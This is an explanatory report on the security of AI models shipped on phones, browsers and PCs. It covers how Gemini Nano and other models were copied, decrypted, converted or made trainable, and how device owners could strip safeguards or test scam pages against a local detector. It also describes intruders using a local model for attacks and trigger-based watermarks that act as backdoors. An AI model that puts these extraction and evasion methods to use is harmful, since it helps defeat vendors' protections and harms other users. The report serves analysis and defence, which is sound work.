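# On-device AI models and the loss of hosted-service protections

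## On-device models and the protections of a hosted service

An on-device AI model runs on the user's own phone or computer, or in their browser, from a file stored on the device. Most people first used language models as hosted services, where the model runs on the provider's servers and the user's device only sends text and shows the reply. By late 2026 both are common. Apple, Google and Microsoft have each built a language model into an operating system or a browser, where it summarizes messages, rewrites paragraphs, takes dictation or flags scams.

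A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the model secret, monitor how people use it and switch it off. If the company ships the model on a device, everyone who owns the device gets a copy, including anyone who wants to take it apart. For security purposes, the model becomes a possessed artifact, meaning a thing its holder can copy, inspect, alter and test without the maker's consent or knowledge. Shipping a model may therefore amount to giving it away, but that conclusion depends on several claims. Checking them requires knowing what the file contains and what a host did with the model while running it.

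### Weights, and the path of one request

A language model has an architecture, which is the layout of a long calculation, and weights, which are the numbers in it that training sets. The architecture usually takes little code. The weights number in the billions and are the product of the data, computing time and staff that the maker paid for. Anyone who has both can run the model. In announcements, weights are usually called "parameters", and their number is given as the model's size.

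The size of a model file depends on the number of weights and how many bits store each one. Training commonly uses 16 bits per weight, so 3 billion weights take up 6 gigabytes. For phones, makers round the weights to far fewer bits, a step known as quantization. The *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025) describes an on-device model with about 3 billion weights at 2 bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes.

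Running a model on an input is called inference. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and multiplies those numbers by the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An ordinary chip can do this arithmetic only while the weights are in readable form somewhere in the machine.

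When a user asks for a summary of an email through a hosted service, the app sends the email over the network with a credential that identifies the account. The provider's server checks the credential and counts the request. It may then pass the text through a safety filter, which is software outside the model that blocks certain inputs or outputs. The model may also decline the request, because most makers give their models refusal training, which teaches them to turn down certain requests. If the model produces a summary, a second filter can check it before the server logs the exchange and sends the summary back. The user can only send inputs and see outputs, which is called black-box access.

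An on-device model summarizes the email without it leaving the phone. Apple has described how this works for its larger on-device model, AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion weights. The phone keeps all of them in flash storage because they would not fit in working memory. When a request comes in, a small part of the network processes it and selects suitable blocks of weights, called "experts". The phone loads these into memory alongside other blocks that are always in use. The resulting model of 1 to 4 billion weights writes the summary, selecting new experts from time to time. Most mixture-of-experts models choose experts for every token, but Apple's chooses them per request because flash storage is too slow to load new ones that often. Someone looking for the weights would therefore find the full set in storage and only part of it in memory, on a device they may well own.

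Chrome's local model is Gemini Nano, the smallest of Google's Gemini family. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the first time a web page calls one of the browser's AI functions, Chrome runs a short graphics program to gauge the computer's speed. It then downloads a version with about 4 billion weights, or one with about 2 billion for slower machines. Some functions, such as proofreading, also need an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes what the base model does. *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* (Chen and Iyengar, 2025) explains that the features share one base model and swap adapters because a separate model for each feature, at several gigabytes apiece, is impractical. What distinguishes a given feature may therefore be stored in a file much smaller than the base model.

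The owner of a phone or laptop that runs a model might gain white-box access, the ability to read the model's weights and the intermediate results of its calculations.

### What a host controls

Secrecy of the weights is the protection people usually think of, and the other protections partly depend on it. As long as only text leaves the server, nobody outside can run or retrain the model.

Users of a hosted model also cannot remove the provider's filters or read their rules, and when someone finds a way around a filter, the provider can tighten it for everyone the same day. The provider can limit requests by capping them or charging for them. Many attacks on models work by trying thousands of variations, and these limits make them slow and expensive. Accounts and logs tie requests to a customer, so the provider can spot a pattern of misuse, close the account and keep a record of what happened.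 Finally, the provider can change or withdraw the model. If a version turns out to be dangerous, the provider can replace it overnight, and no user keeps the old one.

None of these protections is foolproof. People can get past a hosted model's filters by wording their prompts carefully, and a banned user can open another account. An on-device model should therefore be compared with a hosted service that has imperfect controls, some of which work mainly by making abuse tedious.

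Microsoft's guidance for Phi Silica, the small language model in Windows, illustrates which protections are lost when a model runs on-device. The model runs entirely on the PC, and Microsoft receives neither prompts nor outputs. In the same document, Microsoft calls abuse monitoring essential but leaves it to the developers who build apps on the model. They set the filter's thresholds for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and are expected to track how often the filter triggers and keep a kill switch in case of a safety problem. Controls that one company used to exercise over all traffic therefore pass to many developers, each of whom sees only their own app. None of them could monitor an owner who managed to run the weights outside any app.

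The host keeps some control over a model after it moves onto a user's device. According to Google, Chrome checks for a new version of Gemini Nano whenever the browser starts and for new adapters every day, and it switches to a new model without a restart. It also deletes the model when disk space runs low or when an employer's policy forbids it. This control covers the copy in Chrome's own folder but not copies stored elsewhere.

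### What ships in 2026, and why

Some models that now run on people's devices are larger than the phrase "small language model" suggests. Apple's current on-device models are AFM 3 Core, with 3 billion weights, and the 20-billion-weight model described above, which Apple reserves for its most capable hardware. According to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*, phones need 12 gigabytes of memory to run the larger model. Image generation and the hardest reasoning still run on servers in Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple designed to handle requests without storing them.

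Google's models have spread furthest. Google (2026) reported Gemini Nano on more than 140 million Android devices in April. Chrome is a wider deployment, and Chen and Iyengar wrote of reaching hundreds of millions of devices across Chrome, Chromebooks and the Pixel Watch. The browser's installed model takes up about 4 gigabytes and will not download unless the computer has about 20 gigabytes free, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026). Chrome does not hide the file, which is called weights.bin, and some users who found it in the spring of 2026 took it for spyware. Google said the model powers scam detection and functions for developers, and that users can remove it in the browser's settings, in a statement quoted in Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026).

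The newest versions reach far fewer people. In August, Google's list included only seven phones that supported Gemini Nano 4 (Keverenge, *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, 2026). Google has since extended Gemini Intelligence, its package of AI features for phones, to more devices, including the Pixel 10 and the Motorola Signature 27 (Thirumalai, *Gemini Intelligence*, 2026).

On Windows, Phi Silica first ran only on PCs with a dedicated AI chip, but Microsoft now also offers it on ordinary PCs with a suitable graphics card. The Edge browser has its own model, Phi-4-mini, with 4 billion weights. Microsoft (2026) conceded in June that the model's hardware demands had kept it off many machines, and previewed a smaller successor, Aion 1.0 Instruct, that can run without a graphics card. Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026) announced Aion 1.0 Plan, a 14-billion-weight model that apps can use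 to call tools and manage files. Microsoft plans to include it in Windows on capable PCs.

Qualcomm said in September 2026 that its top new mobile chip can run models with 30 billion weights locally, as Antipov (2026) reported for the Russian site SecurityLab in *ИИ на 30 млрд параметров теперь помещается в смартфоне*. These are mixture-of-experts models, and in Qualcomm's example only about 3 billion weights are active at a time, according to tbreak. At 4 bits a weight, the full set would still fill 15 gigabytes of storage. Qualcomm's claim is about what the chip can run, and phone makers have yet to show which models they will put on it. Antipov also points out that the number of weights does not by itself determine how good or fast a model is.

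Some of these models are closely related to models that anyone may download. Gemini Nano 4 builds on Gemma 4, which Google released under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*. Microsoft also promised to publish the weights of Aion 1.0 Instruct. Since Gemma 4 is free and legal to download, someone who extracted Gemini Nano 4 from a phone would gain only whatever Google added in adapting it for Android. Keeping the weights secret matters more for a shipped model with no public counterpart.

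Microsoft lists lower cost, independence from the network, and privacy as reasons for shipping the Edge model, and the other companies give much the same reasons for theirs. Each of these benefits also removes a protection. If the user's text never leaves the laptop, nobody at Microsoft can notice that the user is drafting phishing emails. A model that works offline can be used without anyone's permission. And without a charge for each request, cost doesn't slow down a person who wants to try ten thousand of them. A maker who wants to restore the host's protections will often have to give up some of what made the local model attractive, which is one reason to doubt that better engineering alone will solve the problem.

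### Three attackers

Arguments about on-device security often go wrong because the people arguing have different attackers in mind.

The **device owner** has unlimited time with the device and can install any software on it or open its case. Most owners have no interest in attacking the model, but one who does wants either the weights, perhaps to save the cost of training a competing model, or the model without its safeguards. If the attack succeeds, the maker loses a secret, and other people may be harmed by what the model helps someone do without its safeguards.

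An **intruder** who breaks into a victim's device can use the model already there without copying its weights. Fleshman and Lucas (2026), in *Living off the Local Model*, measured how much Gemini Nano in Chrome would help an attacker who had got in as an ordinary user, for example by phishing. In one test, the model caught 93 percent of the files that contained passwords or keys, though it also flagged many harmless decoys. In a simulated operation of several steps, it succeeded in 60 percent of trials when given only a general goal and in 82 percent (41 of 50) when the researchers supplied a numbered plan, which suggests that it is poor at planning but usable as an assistant. Fleshman and Lucas stress that defenders have no key to cancel, no provider watching for abuse and no network traffic to block, as they would if the attacker depended on a hosted model. Google does not count this as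 a flaw in Chrome, whose security policy excludes attackers who can already run code as the user, and it closed the researchers' report without a fix. Protection therefore falls to the device's owner or the owner's employer, who can disable the model.

The last of the three is a person who **studies their own copy to attack other people**. This person has everything the device owner has, but may not care about the weights themselves. They study the model because millions of other devices run it. For example, a fraudster with a local copy of Chrome's scam detector could test drafts of a fake page in private and send out only a version that passed. With a hosted detector, every draft would be a request that the provider might notice.

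A defense that works against one of these people may not work against another. Encrypting the model file is meant to stop the owner from copying it. It does not stop an intruder who uses the model through the browser, as any web page would, and it may not stop the fraudster, who only needs to see the model's verdicts.

### The equivalence claim

The argument that shipping a model gives it away can now be set out in steps:

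1. The owner of a device can read whatever the device stores and computes.
2. So the owner can copy the weights.
3. Whoever has a copy can strip its safeguards, use it without limit or notice, and keep it for good.
4. So shipping a model is as good as publishing it.

The premises seem intuitive, and they can fail in different ways. The sections below compare them with what attackers and defenders have achieved.

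Premise 1 is a claim about hardware. Manufacturers build parts of some chips to keep secrets even from the person holding the phone, so the premise depends on how well those parts resist a determined owner and whether a whole model fits inside them. Premise 2 adds that reading the weights leads to a working copy. An owner might see fragments of the weights in memory, or find a file that only one kind of chip can use, and still need more work to make a working copy.

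Premise 3 combines several losses that could occur separately. Retraining a model to drop its refusals requires the weights, or at least a way to alter them. Using it thousands of times unobserved requires only the device, as the intruder's case shows, so a maker could make premise 2 entirely false and still have lost its limits and logs. Keeping the model permanently requires a copy that the maker's updates cannot reach.

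The conclusion depends on an assumption missing from the list. Publishing a model makes it available to everyone who wants it, while extracting one takes skill and patience. Extraction has the same effect as publication only if someone who succeeds posts the weights for everyone else while the model is still worth having. The conclusion also applies only to models that ship on devices, which excludes Apple's most capable model and its image generator because both run on servers.

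## Copying models out of apps, browsers and operating systems

Premise 2 of the equivalence argument is that the owner of a device can copy the weights. People have taken possession of many on-device models, but to different degrees. It helps to distinguish four degrees of possession, because a maker who has lost control of a model in one way may keep it in another.

| Degree | What the attacker has | What they still need from the vendor |
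|---|---|---|
| Calling | Answers to any number of inputs | The app or library, with the model in place |
| Moving | The model's files, running on another machine | Usually a library that reads the vendor's format |
| Converting | The weights in a standard format that common AI tools can open | Nothing |
| Retraining | A version of the model with changed behavior | Nothing |

An attacker who only calls the model gets black-box access. Moving the model elsewhere gives the attacker a copy that the vendor can't update, though the attacker may be unable to interpret the file. Converting the file gives white-box access in a usable form. Retraining the model takes further work, because phone formats usually leave out what a computer needs for backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors.

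Calling a model often requires no attack. Since version 148, Chrome has let any web page send free-form prompts to Gemini Nano, according to *Inside Chrome's / Edge's silent 4GB AI install*, an investigation of the two browsers by the developer Gariépy. An attack on a browser's model therefore starts when someone tries to move it out of the browser, while an attack on a model inside an ordinary app starts with calling it, because the developer never meant outsiders to use it.

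### What researchers found in Android apps

Most of the evidence on extraction comes from small, single-purpose models, and much of it predates language models on phones. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese stores, using a program that searched each app's code for traces of known AI libraries and its files for likely models. To detect encryption, the program measured how random each model file looked, since encrypted data look almost perfectly random and ordinary model files do not. It found 1,468 apps with on-device models. In 602 of them, or 41 percent, the models were not encrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy them.

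An app with an encrypted model has to decrypt it before running it. Sun and colleagues ran such apps on their own phone, searched the memory for the decrypted model, and report finding it in 66 percent of the apps. That figure presumably covers only the apps they tested this way, because the 18 distinct models they recovered were used in 347 apps, or 43 percent of all those with protected models. The models are so widely shared because companies such as SenseTime and Face++ license the same face-recognition software to many developers, and a leak from one app exposes the model in all of them. Some owners had encrypted a model several times, but it was still readable in memory. Sun and colleagues deliberately used simple tools, and regard their results as a lower bound on what attackers could do.

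However, a model recovered from memory doesn't always run. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the same method on newer apps, and in a pilot it failed for nearly half of the encrypted models. Some recovered files lacked the description of inputs and outputs that a program needs to use the model. In other cases the method searched the wrong place and found nothing valid. On a larger set of 21 encrypted models, the older method recovered a third, while an improved version that also tracked how the app used its model recovered 90 percent. Premise 2 needed a step from reading the weights to having a working copy, and in these tests the success of that step depended largely on the method.

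*DeMistify* (Ren, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that runs a model through the app that contains it, so an attacker doesn't need to extract the model. Developers often store a model in an undocumented format or make the app check a license before loading it, but the app's own code must be able to read the format and pass the check. The tool finds the functions through which an app passes inputs to its model and calls them with inputs the attacker chooses. The researchers tested it on 1,511 of the most-installed Google Play apps with on-device models, as of September 2021, and got meaningful results from 1,250, or 83 percent. It also worked on 88 percent of the 821 apps that used a custom format.

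On the scale above, this is calling, the weakest degree, and the attacker still depends on the app. It can still hurt the developer. Ren and colleagues point out that someone could run the app on a rented server and offer its model to the public as a free service. Encrypting the model doesn't prevent this, because the app decrypts it every time it runs. The tool works only on Android, and it assumes that common tools can unpack the app, which heavy hardening by the developer can prevent.

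More recent counts are larger but no more representative of the models that now matter most. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defenses, cites an analysis that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. For *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues collected 63,121 apps and found 403 that used TFLite, Google's format for on-device models. Those apps contained 1,345 unprotected models and 21 encrypted ones, so under 2 percent were encrypted. That is a far lower rate of protection than Sun and colleagues found, but the samples differ too much to show a trend. Sun and colleagues drew mostly on Chinese stores, counted apps rather than models, and included every format they could recognize.

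Most of the models from the 403 apps were under 30 megabytes, less than a hundredth of the size of Gemini Nano in Chrome. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for language models or image generators. Such a count might not be very informative, since many apps now share one model supplied by the browser or operating system. For those apps, the important question is whether anyone has copied the few shared models, each present on millions of devices.

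### The Gemini Nano copies

Google began putting Gemini Nano into Chrome in mid-2024, and copies got out within weeks. On June 25, Browsertech Digest's *Trying out Chrome's Gemini API* (2024) mentioned that an unofficial dump of the weights was already circulating. The user oongaboongahacker had posted a 1.78-gigabyte file, *Gemini-Nano / weights.bin*, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The file came from version 128 of Chrome Canary, the browser's early test edition.

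The extraction took no great skill. The programmer Simon Willison came across a model file of about 1.7 gigabytes in Chrome Canary's data folder while waiting for the download to finish (*Chrome Prompt Playground*, 2024). The page that accompanies the posted copy, *Gemini Nano Extracted from Chrome Canary Version 128.0.6557.0*, explains how to run it with MediaPipe, a free Google library for running AI models. This counts as moving in the sense used here because the copy works without Chrome's built-in AI functions, although it still relies on Google's software to read the file.

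Other people then tried to use the model without Google's software. A user called QuietImpostor converted the weights to safetensors, a standard format for sharing models. The first version, *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors / model.safetensors*, was 13 gigabytes. A second, *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors-V2*, was 6.49 gigabytes and included the conversion script and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

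Browsertech Digest reported that Gemini Nano came in two sizes, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion weights, but could not tell which one Chrome had. The 13-gigabyte converted file, at 32 bits per weight, holds 3.25 billion weights, and the 6.49-gigabyte one, at 16 bits, holds almost exactly the same number, so Chrome evidently had the larger model. Google's original file therefore used between 4 and 5 bits per weight. The converted files are several times bigger but no more precise, because conversion cannot recover the precision lost when Google rounded the weights.

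It is less clear how well the converted model worked. A user reported on the discussion page for QuietImpostor's *Gemini-Nano-Safetensors* that running it produced an error. Running converted weights also requires code that reproduces the model's architecture exactly, which Google had not published for Gemini Nano. The GitHub project *Gemini Nano* was an attempt to write code that could run the extracted weights. QuietImpostor also posted *Gemini-Nano-Gemmafied-V2*, whose name suggests an attempt to rearrange the weights to fit Google's open Gemma models, for which working code already exists. People therefore at least converted the weights to another file format, but no retrained Gemini Nano seems to have appeared.

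Later versions of Chrome made the copies harder to use. According to Gariépy, who examined Chrome 147, community projects kept the MediaPipe method working until about version 135. From version 138 the model came with a more complicated set of files, and the method became unreliable. Gariépy found no confirmed case of anyone running an extracted copy of the newer model, which Chrome labels v3Nano.

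This is weak evidence that Google has closed the gap. The file still sits in an ordinary folder under its old name, and Gariépy describes the change as tighter coupling between the file and the software that reads it, which may be unrelated to security. Google has since given developers direct access to LiteRT-LM, which Chen and Iyengar describe as the engine that has been running Gemini Nano in Chrome. That reduces one obstacle, though it is unclear whether the public version will open the current file. People may also have lost interest in copying the model now that any web page can call it for free.

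Google does not seem to have tried to remove the 2024 copy. It was still on Hugging Face in July 2026, two years after the upload, and no takedown request from Google is publicly known. Google may have complained privately, but if so, the complaint did not get the copy removed. The copy had attracted little attention by March 2025, when oongaboongahacker's *Gemini-Nano* page had 19 "likes". Hugging Face does not track downloads for it, so the number of people who have the file is unknown.

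Google has never released Gemini Nano's weights, according to the developer's blog post *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, but it may have seen little left to protect because the free Gemma models are so closely related. In the forum thread *Will Gemma 3n be built in Chrome?*, the Chrome product manager Kenji Baheux invited developers to try the open Gemma 3n because their comments would inform the next Gemini Nano. When PiunikaWeb (2026) tested Chrome's local AI in June, the browser downloaded a Gemma model by default until the tester enabled Gemini Nano. Microsoft has even less to protect in Edge, because it publishes Phi-4-mini under a permissive license and anyone can download the original weights.

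Premise 2 was therefore true for the 2024 version of Gemini Nano. The extra assumption needed to get from extraction to publication was also true, since one person copied the model and everyone else could download it. Operating systems are a harder test because their makers encrypt some of the models they ship, including the text-recognition model in Windows.

### From a copy to a trainable model

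Several research tools can make small models from apps trainable again. *SoK*, a survey of security for AI on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes two, REOM and TIM, that convert an inference-only model into one that supports backpropagation. Another, REDLC, handles models that the developer has compiled into a program, leaving no separate model file. It reconstructs a trainable version from the program's instructions. Researchers have mostly used REOM and TIM to look for inputs that fool a model, not to give it new abilities, but both uses need backpropagation.

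In their survey, Huang, Zheng and colleagues nonetheless caution that model stealing is "far from trivial" outside the laboratory, because developers can write their own encryption and use unusual AI software, and a tool that recognizes one app's model may miss another's. They also distinguish gaining access to a model from recovering it in complete, reusable form. Their caution applies most to attacks on thousands of apps at once. An attacker who wants one valuable model needs to succeed only once and can study a single app by hand for as long as necessary.

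### Proving that a copy is yours

Someone who steals a model may rename or encrypt it before putting it in their own app. Watermarking is meant to let the owner prove where the model came from. In the version suited to this situation, the owner secretly makes the model give a particular wrong answer to images that contain a specific small pattern, called a trigger. The owner can then test a suspect app with such images, without seeing the model's weights.

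Owners normally add a watermark during training, and many app developers don't know how to do this. *THEMIS* is a tool that lets app stores add one to models developers have already submitted. The store extracts the model from the app, much as a thief would, and rebuilds its read-only file in a form that allows changes. It then alters some weights to add the watermark, puts the model back and publishes the app.

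The alteration takes one calculation and no training. It applies to a model's last layer, which turns an internal description of each image into a score for every possible label. Let *X* hold the descriptions of a set of images, *W* the layer's weights, and *b* a fixed offset for each label. The scores are then

*T* = *XW* + *b*.

The tool runs images that carry the trigger through the model and swaps two scores for each, so that the highest score falls on the watermark label and not on the true one. Calling the swapped scores *T*′, it solves for the weights that would have produced them:

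*W*′ = *X*⁺(*T*′ − *b*).

Here *X*⁺ is the Moore–Penrose inverse of *X*, which gives the best fit when no exact solution exists. The tool replaces *W* in the model with *W*′.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared 100 watermarked models with 100 clean ones and chose to count a watermark as present when the trigger works at least 40 percent of the time. In their tests on image classifiers, the trigger worked 85 percent of the time on average even when the store had no data of the kind the model was trained on. Watermarking without such data reduced accuracy on normal images by almost 13 percentage points at worst, compared with under one point when the store had plenty of suitable data. The tool then watermarked 327 of the 403 real apps, or 81 percent, though this does not measure how many thieves a store would catch. The remaining apps either resisted repackaging or had encrypted models that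 the tool could not extract.

A watermark may not survive a capable thief. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested theirs against thieves who train a surrogate model, a new model that imitates the original's answers, and the watermark carried over. But they did not test fine-tuning or pruning (removing some of the weights), two common ways to erase a watermark, because shipped models do not support backpropagation. REOM and TIM remove that restriction, and the watermark has not been tested against a thief who can retrain the model.

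The method also puts honest users at risk, because this kind of watermark is technically a backdoor. One of the real apps identifies a stop sign with the trigger on it as a different traffic sign. Anyone who discovered the trigger could use it against the app's users. Huang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could misuse the tool to plant backdoors of their own, and propose restricting it to verified app stores.

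*THEMIS* describes a watermarking method for classifiers. The method also worked on two small models that detect the sentiment of a text, but the paper does not test it on models that write text or generate images. A watermark would not have helped Google much with the 2024 copy of Gemini Nano, since the uploader put the model's origin in the title of the upload.

### Legal claims over extracted weights

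Even after a vendor identifies a copied model as its own, it needs a legal right to enforce. Copyright would be the most convenient, because hosting sites commonly remove files when a copyright owner sends a notice. But it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. American copyright law protects only works of human authorship, and an automated calculation sets the weights. A company could argue that its staff chose the training data and shaped the model's style, but it would probably have to show that those creative choices survive in the weights in some recognizable form. This would be awkward for companies that told courts, when authors sued them, that the works they trained on do not survive in the model. Other countries apply different tests, so protection for the same file may vary by country.

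Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, regardless of who authored it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A vendor that puts a readable file on hundreds of millions of computers will struggle to meet that condition. American law also generally allows people to reverse-engineer a product they obtained lawfully, though a contract may forbid it. Encryption can therefore help the vendor in court even if attackers break it, because it shows that the vendor tried to keep the model secret. Once the weights have spread widely, the vendor may still have a claim against the person who leaked them, but it will find it hard to stop everyone else from using them because they are no longer secret.

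Contracts have a similar gap. Gariépy notes that Google has not licensed the file in Chrome for redistribution, so posting it may well have broken Google's terms. The uploader disclaimed ownership and linked to Google's policy on the use of generative AI. But someone who downloads the copy from Hugging Face has made no agreement with Google. In its *Gemma Terms of Use*, Google tries to reach such people by defining Gemma as the listed models "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". Those terms do not cover Gemini Nano, and a contract's definition does not bind someone who never accepted the contract. The definition would have real force only if copyright protected the weights, since anyone copying them would then need a license from Google.

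Google does assert its rights when people copy its hosted models. Futurism's *Stealing from Thieves* reported that in February 2026 Google accused commercial actors of trying to clone Gemini by sending it up to 100,000 queries, which Google called intellectual property theft and a violation of its terms of service. A host can enforce such terms by refusing further requests, but Google can't do this to someone running a downloaded copy of Gemini Nano, because their requests don't go to Google.

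## Encrypting the model file

Google kept Gemini Nano in a readable file, and people copied it within weeks. The obvious remedy is to encrypt the file, scrambling it so that only someone with the key, a long random number, can unscramble it. The usual choice is AES, a standard cipher whose workings are public, with keys of 128 or 256 bits. Trying all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion keys per second. Instead of guessing the key, attackers look for where the vendor put it, or let the device decrypt the model and then read the result.

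### What happens when an encrypted model loads

Call the weights *W* and the key *K*. The vendor encrypts the weights and ships the file

*C* = *E*(*K*, *W*).

The device reverses this by computing

*W* = *D*(*K*, *C*).

The cipher's procedures for encrypting and decrypting, *E* and *D*, are public. When an app loads its model, it reads the encrypted file *C* from storage, obtains the key *K*, and runs *D*. The plain weights *W* are then in working memory, and the processor can start multiplying the user's input by them. The file in storage stays encrypted.

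The unencrypted weights have to remain in memory for as long as the app uses the model. *MLModelAsset(specification:blobMapping:) with mlprogram model*, a post on Apple's forum, describes a developer's attempt to encrypt the model in an iPhone and Mac app. The app decrypted the model in memory to keep any readable copy off the disk. If the app then discarded the decrypted data, the model crashed or returned meaningless numbers. Loading the model this way was also drastically slower. The fast method briefly wrote the decrypted weights to disk, which the developer wanted to avoid.

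Cryptographic methods can compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but they are far too slow for a language model on a phone. In practice, a device that runs an encrypted model has both the key and the decrypted weights.

Encryption was designed for a different situation, in which the sender trusts the recipient. If Alice sends Bob an encrypted message, an eavesdropper may capture *C* and know *D*, but only Alice and Bob have *K*. Doctorow (2004), in *Microsoft Research DRM talk*, contrasted this with digital rights management (DRM), the locks that publishers put on films and music, where "the attacker is also the recipient". Someone who buys a film expects to watch it, so the seller has to supply the encrypted film, a player that can decrypt it, and the key.

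The device owner is in the same position as Doctorow's film buyer, with one difference that favors the vendor. A film has to be shown on a screen, where somebody can record it, but a model's user needs only its answers. The weights could therefore in principle stay inside sealed hardware, which is the idea behind enclaves.

### Three places for the key

The simplest option is to write the decryption key into the program, which lets the app work offline from the first launch. But every copy of the app then contains the same key, so one person who finds it can decrypt the model for everyone. Developers can disguise the key, for example by computing it from values scattered around the program, but the program has to assemble it to decrypt the model, and the device's owner can observe the program as it runs.

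A server can instead send the key when the app first loads the model. Anyone who unpacks the app without running it finds an encrypted file and no key. The vendor can also try to withhold the key from modified apps. But to work offline after the first load, the app has to store the key on the device.

Many phones and PCs can also hold keys in hardware that uses them without revealing them. A vendor can encrypt the large model file once and then encrypt its short key separately for each device, so that only that device's hardware can recover the key. Bang and Lee's *On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption* describes a prototype that uses a TPM, a security chip common in PCs. The prototype encrypts only the layers most important to the model's task, and a copy of the file is unusable on any machine without that particular chip. The chip can also block decryption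 unless the machine started up with the expected software. But the model still runs in the ordinary way, so an owner with full control of the original machine can look for the decrypted layers in its memory.

Hardware storage therefore stops people from moving the file to another device, but does less against the owner of the device that holds the key. The Android Open Source Project's *Features* makes a similar point about keys in general, saying that keys that can never leave the hardware "don't provide much security if an attacker can use them at will". Android therefore restricts who can use a key. For example, it ties keys to the operating system the phone started with, so an owner who installs a modified system can no longer use the old keys. This blocks one common way of taking full control of a phone, but it doesn't stop an owner who takes control through a bug while the original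 system is running.

Samsung offers developers a similar service through Knox, its security platform. Samsung promises in *Machine Learning and Neural Model encryption* that the unencrypted model is never stored on the device, and says in *Encrypt and execute model* that developers can publish the encrypted package without exposing the model. Any sound cipher would allow that as long as the key stays secret. Protecting the model while it runs is harder and depends on how well Samsung isolates the process from the rest of the phone.

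### Apple's Core ML encryption

Core ML is Apple's software for running AI models in apps on its devices. Apple introduced encryption for Core ML models in a 2020 developer talk, *Use model deployment and security with Core ML*. The developer requests a key through Xcode, Apple's programming tool. Apple's server generates the key, keeps it and sends the developer a copy. Xcode then converts the model into the form that devices run and encrypts the result. When a user's device first loads the model, the operating system fetches the key from Apple and stores it, so later loads need no network connection. Developers load an encrypted model the same way as any other, according to Apple's current documentation, *Encrypting a Model in Your App*.

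Apple promises that the model stays encrypted in storage and during download ("at rest and in transit") and that the decrypted version exists only in memory. It doesn't promise to stop the device's owner from reading that memory.

The key seems well protected. In *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, security consultant Pastuszak (2026) found that Apple encrypts these models with AES-128 and handles the key with FairPlay, its heavily obfuscated DRM system. He worked out much of the file's structure but could not extract the key. Instead, he attached a debugger to a running app and called its prediction functions with his own inputs, which counts only as calling the model on the earlier scale of possession.

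This is some evidence against Doctorow's claim that DRM systems are broken within minutes or days, and only rarely last months. Apple's scheme was more than five years old when Pastuszak tried to break it. But he is one attacker, and he describes attacking the key and the prediction functions, not the unencrypted weights in memory, where Sun and colleagues had found the models of many protected Android apps.

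Apple's scheme can also stop models from loading for honest users. In July 2025, encrypted models that ran entirely on the phone and had worked for months stopped loading in several developers' apps because Apple's server reported no record of their keys. In the forum thread *ML models failed to decrypt and load*, one developer wrote that the problem had affected every user of their released app, which seems to conflict with Apple's assurance that a device fetches the key only once. The problem went away within about a day, and the developers suspected an outage at Apple. Another developer reported in *Core ML model decryption on Intel chips* that an encrypted model loaded on Macs with Apple's own chips but not on a 2019 MacBook Air with an Intel chip.

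Apple seems to leave many of the small models in its own operating systems unencrypted, such as those that sort text messages and predict when to finish charging. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files, mostly from the system software that Apple offers for download. They found readable weights in 368 of them and no encryption they could recognize in any. The figure of 368 is rough because they examined only a small sample of each file and may have missed some readable weights, while some of the samples they counted contained just one repeated number. They also converted 155 compiled models into a format that Apple's public tools can open.

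For these models, Apple relies on a sealed system volume, a part of the disk whose contents the device checks when it starts. The seal stops people from changing the models but not from reading them. Apple may leave models such as the battery predictor unencrypted because it sees little in them worth stealing. It does encrypt the safety-rule files that accompany its language models, but outsiders have decrypted them.

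### The text-recognition model in Windows

The Snipping Tool, the screenshot app in Windows 11, can read the text in an image without an internet connection. Microsoft encrypted the tool's text-recognition model with AES-256, which has longer keys than the cipher Apple uses, but put a fixed key in the program. Outsiders recovered that key, so its extra length did not protect the model. Pastuszak could not get Apple's shorter key.

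The first people to reuse the model did so without the key. A programmer called b1tg studied a September 2024 version of the Snipping Tool and worked out how the app passes images to Microsoft's text-recognition library. Any program that calls the library the same way gets back the text in an image, because the library decrypts the model no matter which program calls it. b1tg also tried to run the model on Linux, but failed.

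Other programmers turned this work into public packages. One for the language Python first appeared in April 2025 and had gone through 11 releases by October, according to piwheels' *oneocr* (2025). Users have to supply Microsoft's files themselves, according to the package's page on PyPI, the main catalog of Python software. The package is about 13 kilobytes and doesn't include the model, so its author isn't distributing Microsoft's work. It includes a small web server that anyone can use to turn the on-device model into a hosted service. Docs.rs' *oneocr-rs* describes a similar package for the language Rust, which credits b1tg and gives a Snipping Tool version from April 2025 as its example.

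Another developer, OneOCR Dev, reports in *OneOCR* breaking the encryption itself and finding 34 separate models in the file. One finds lines of text, one identifies the script, nine read characters in different scripts, and most of the others estimate how reliable the reading is. Microsoft had stored some of the weights in 23 of the models in its own format, and the developer replaced those parts with standard equivalents. The models now open in free software on any operating system, which counts as conversion on the scale of possession.

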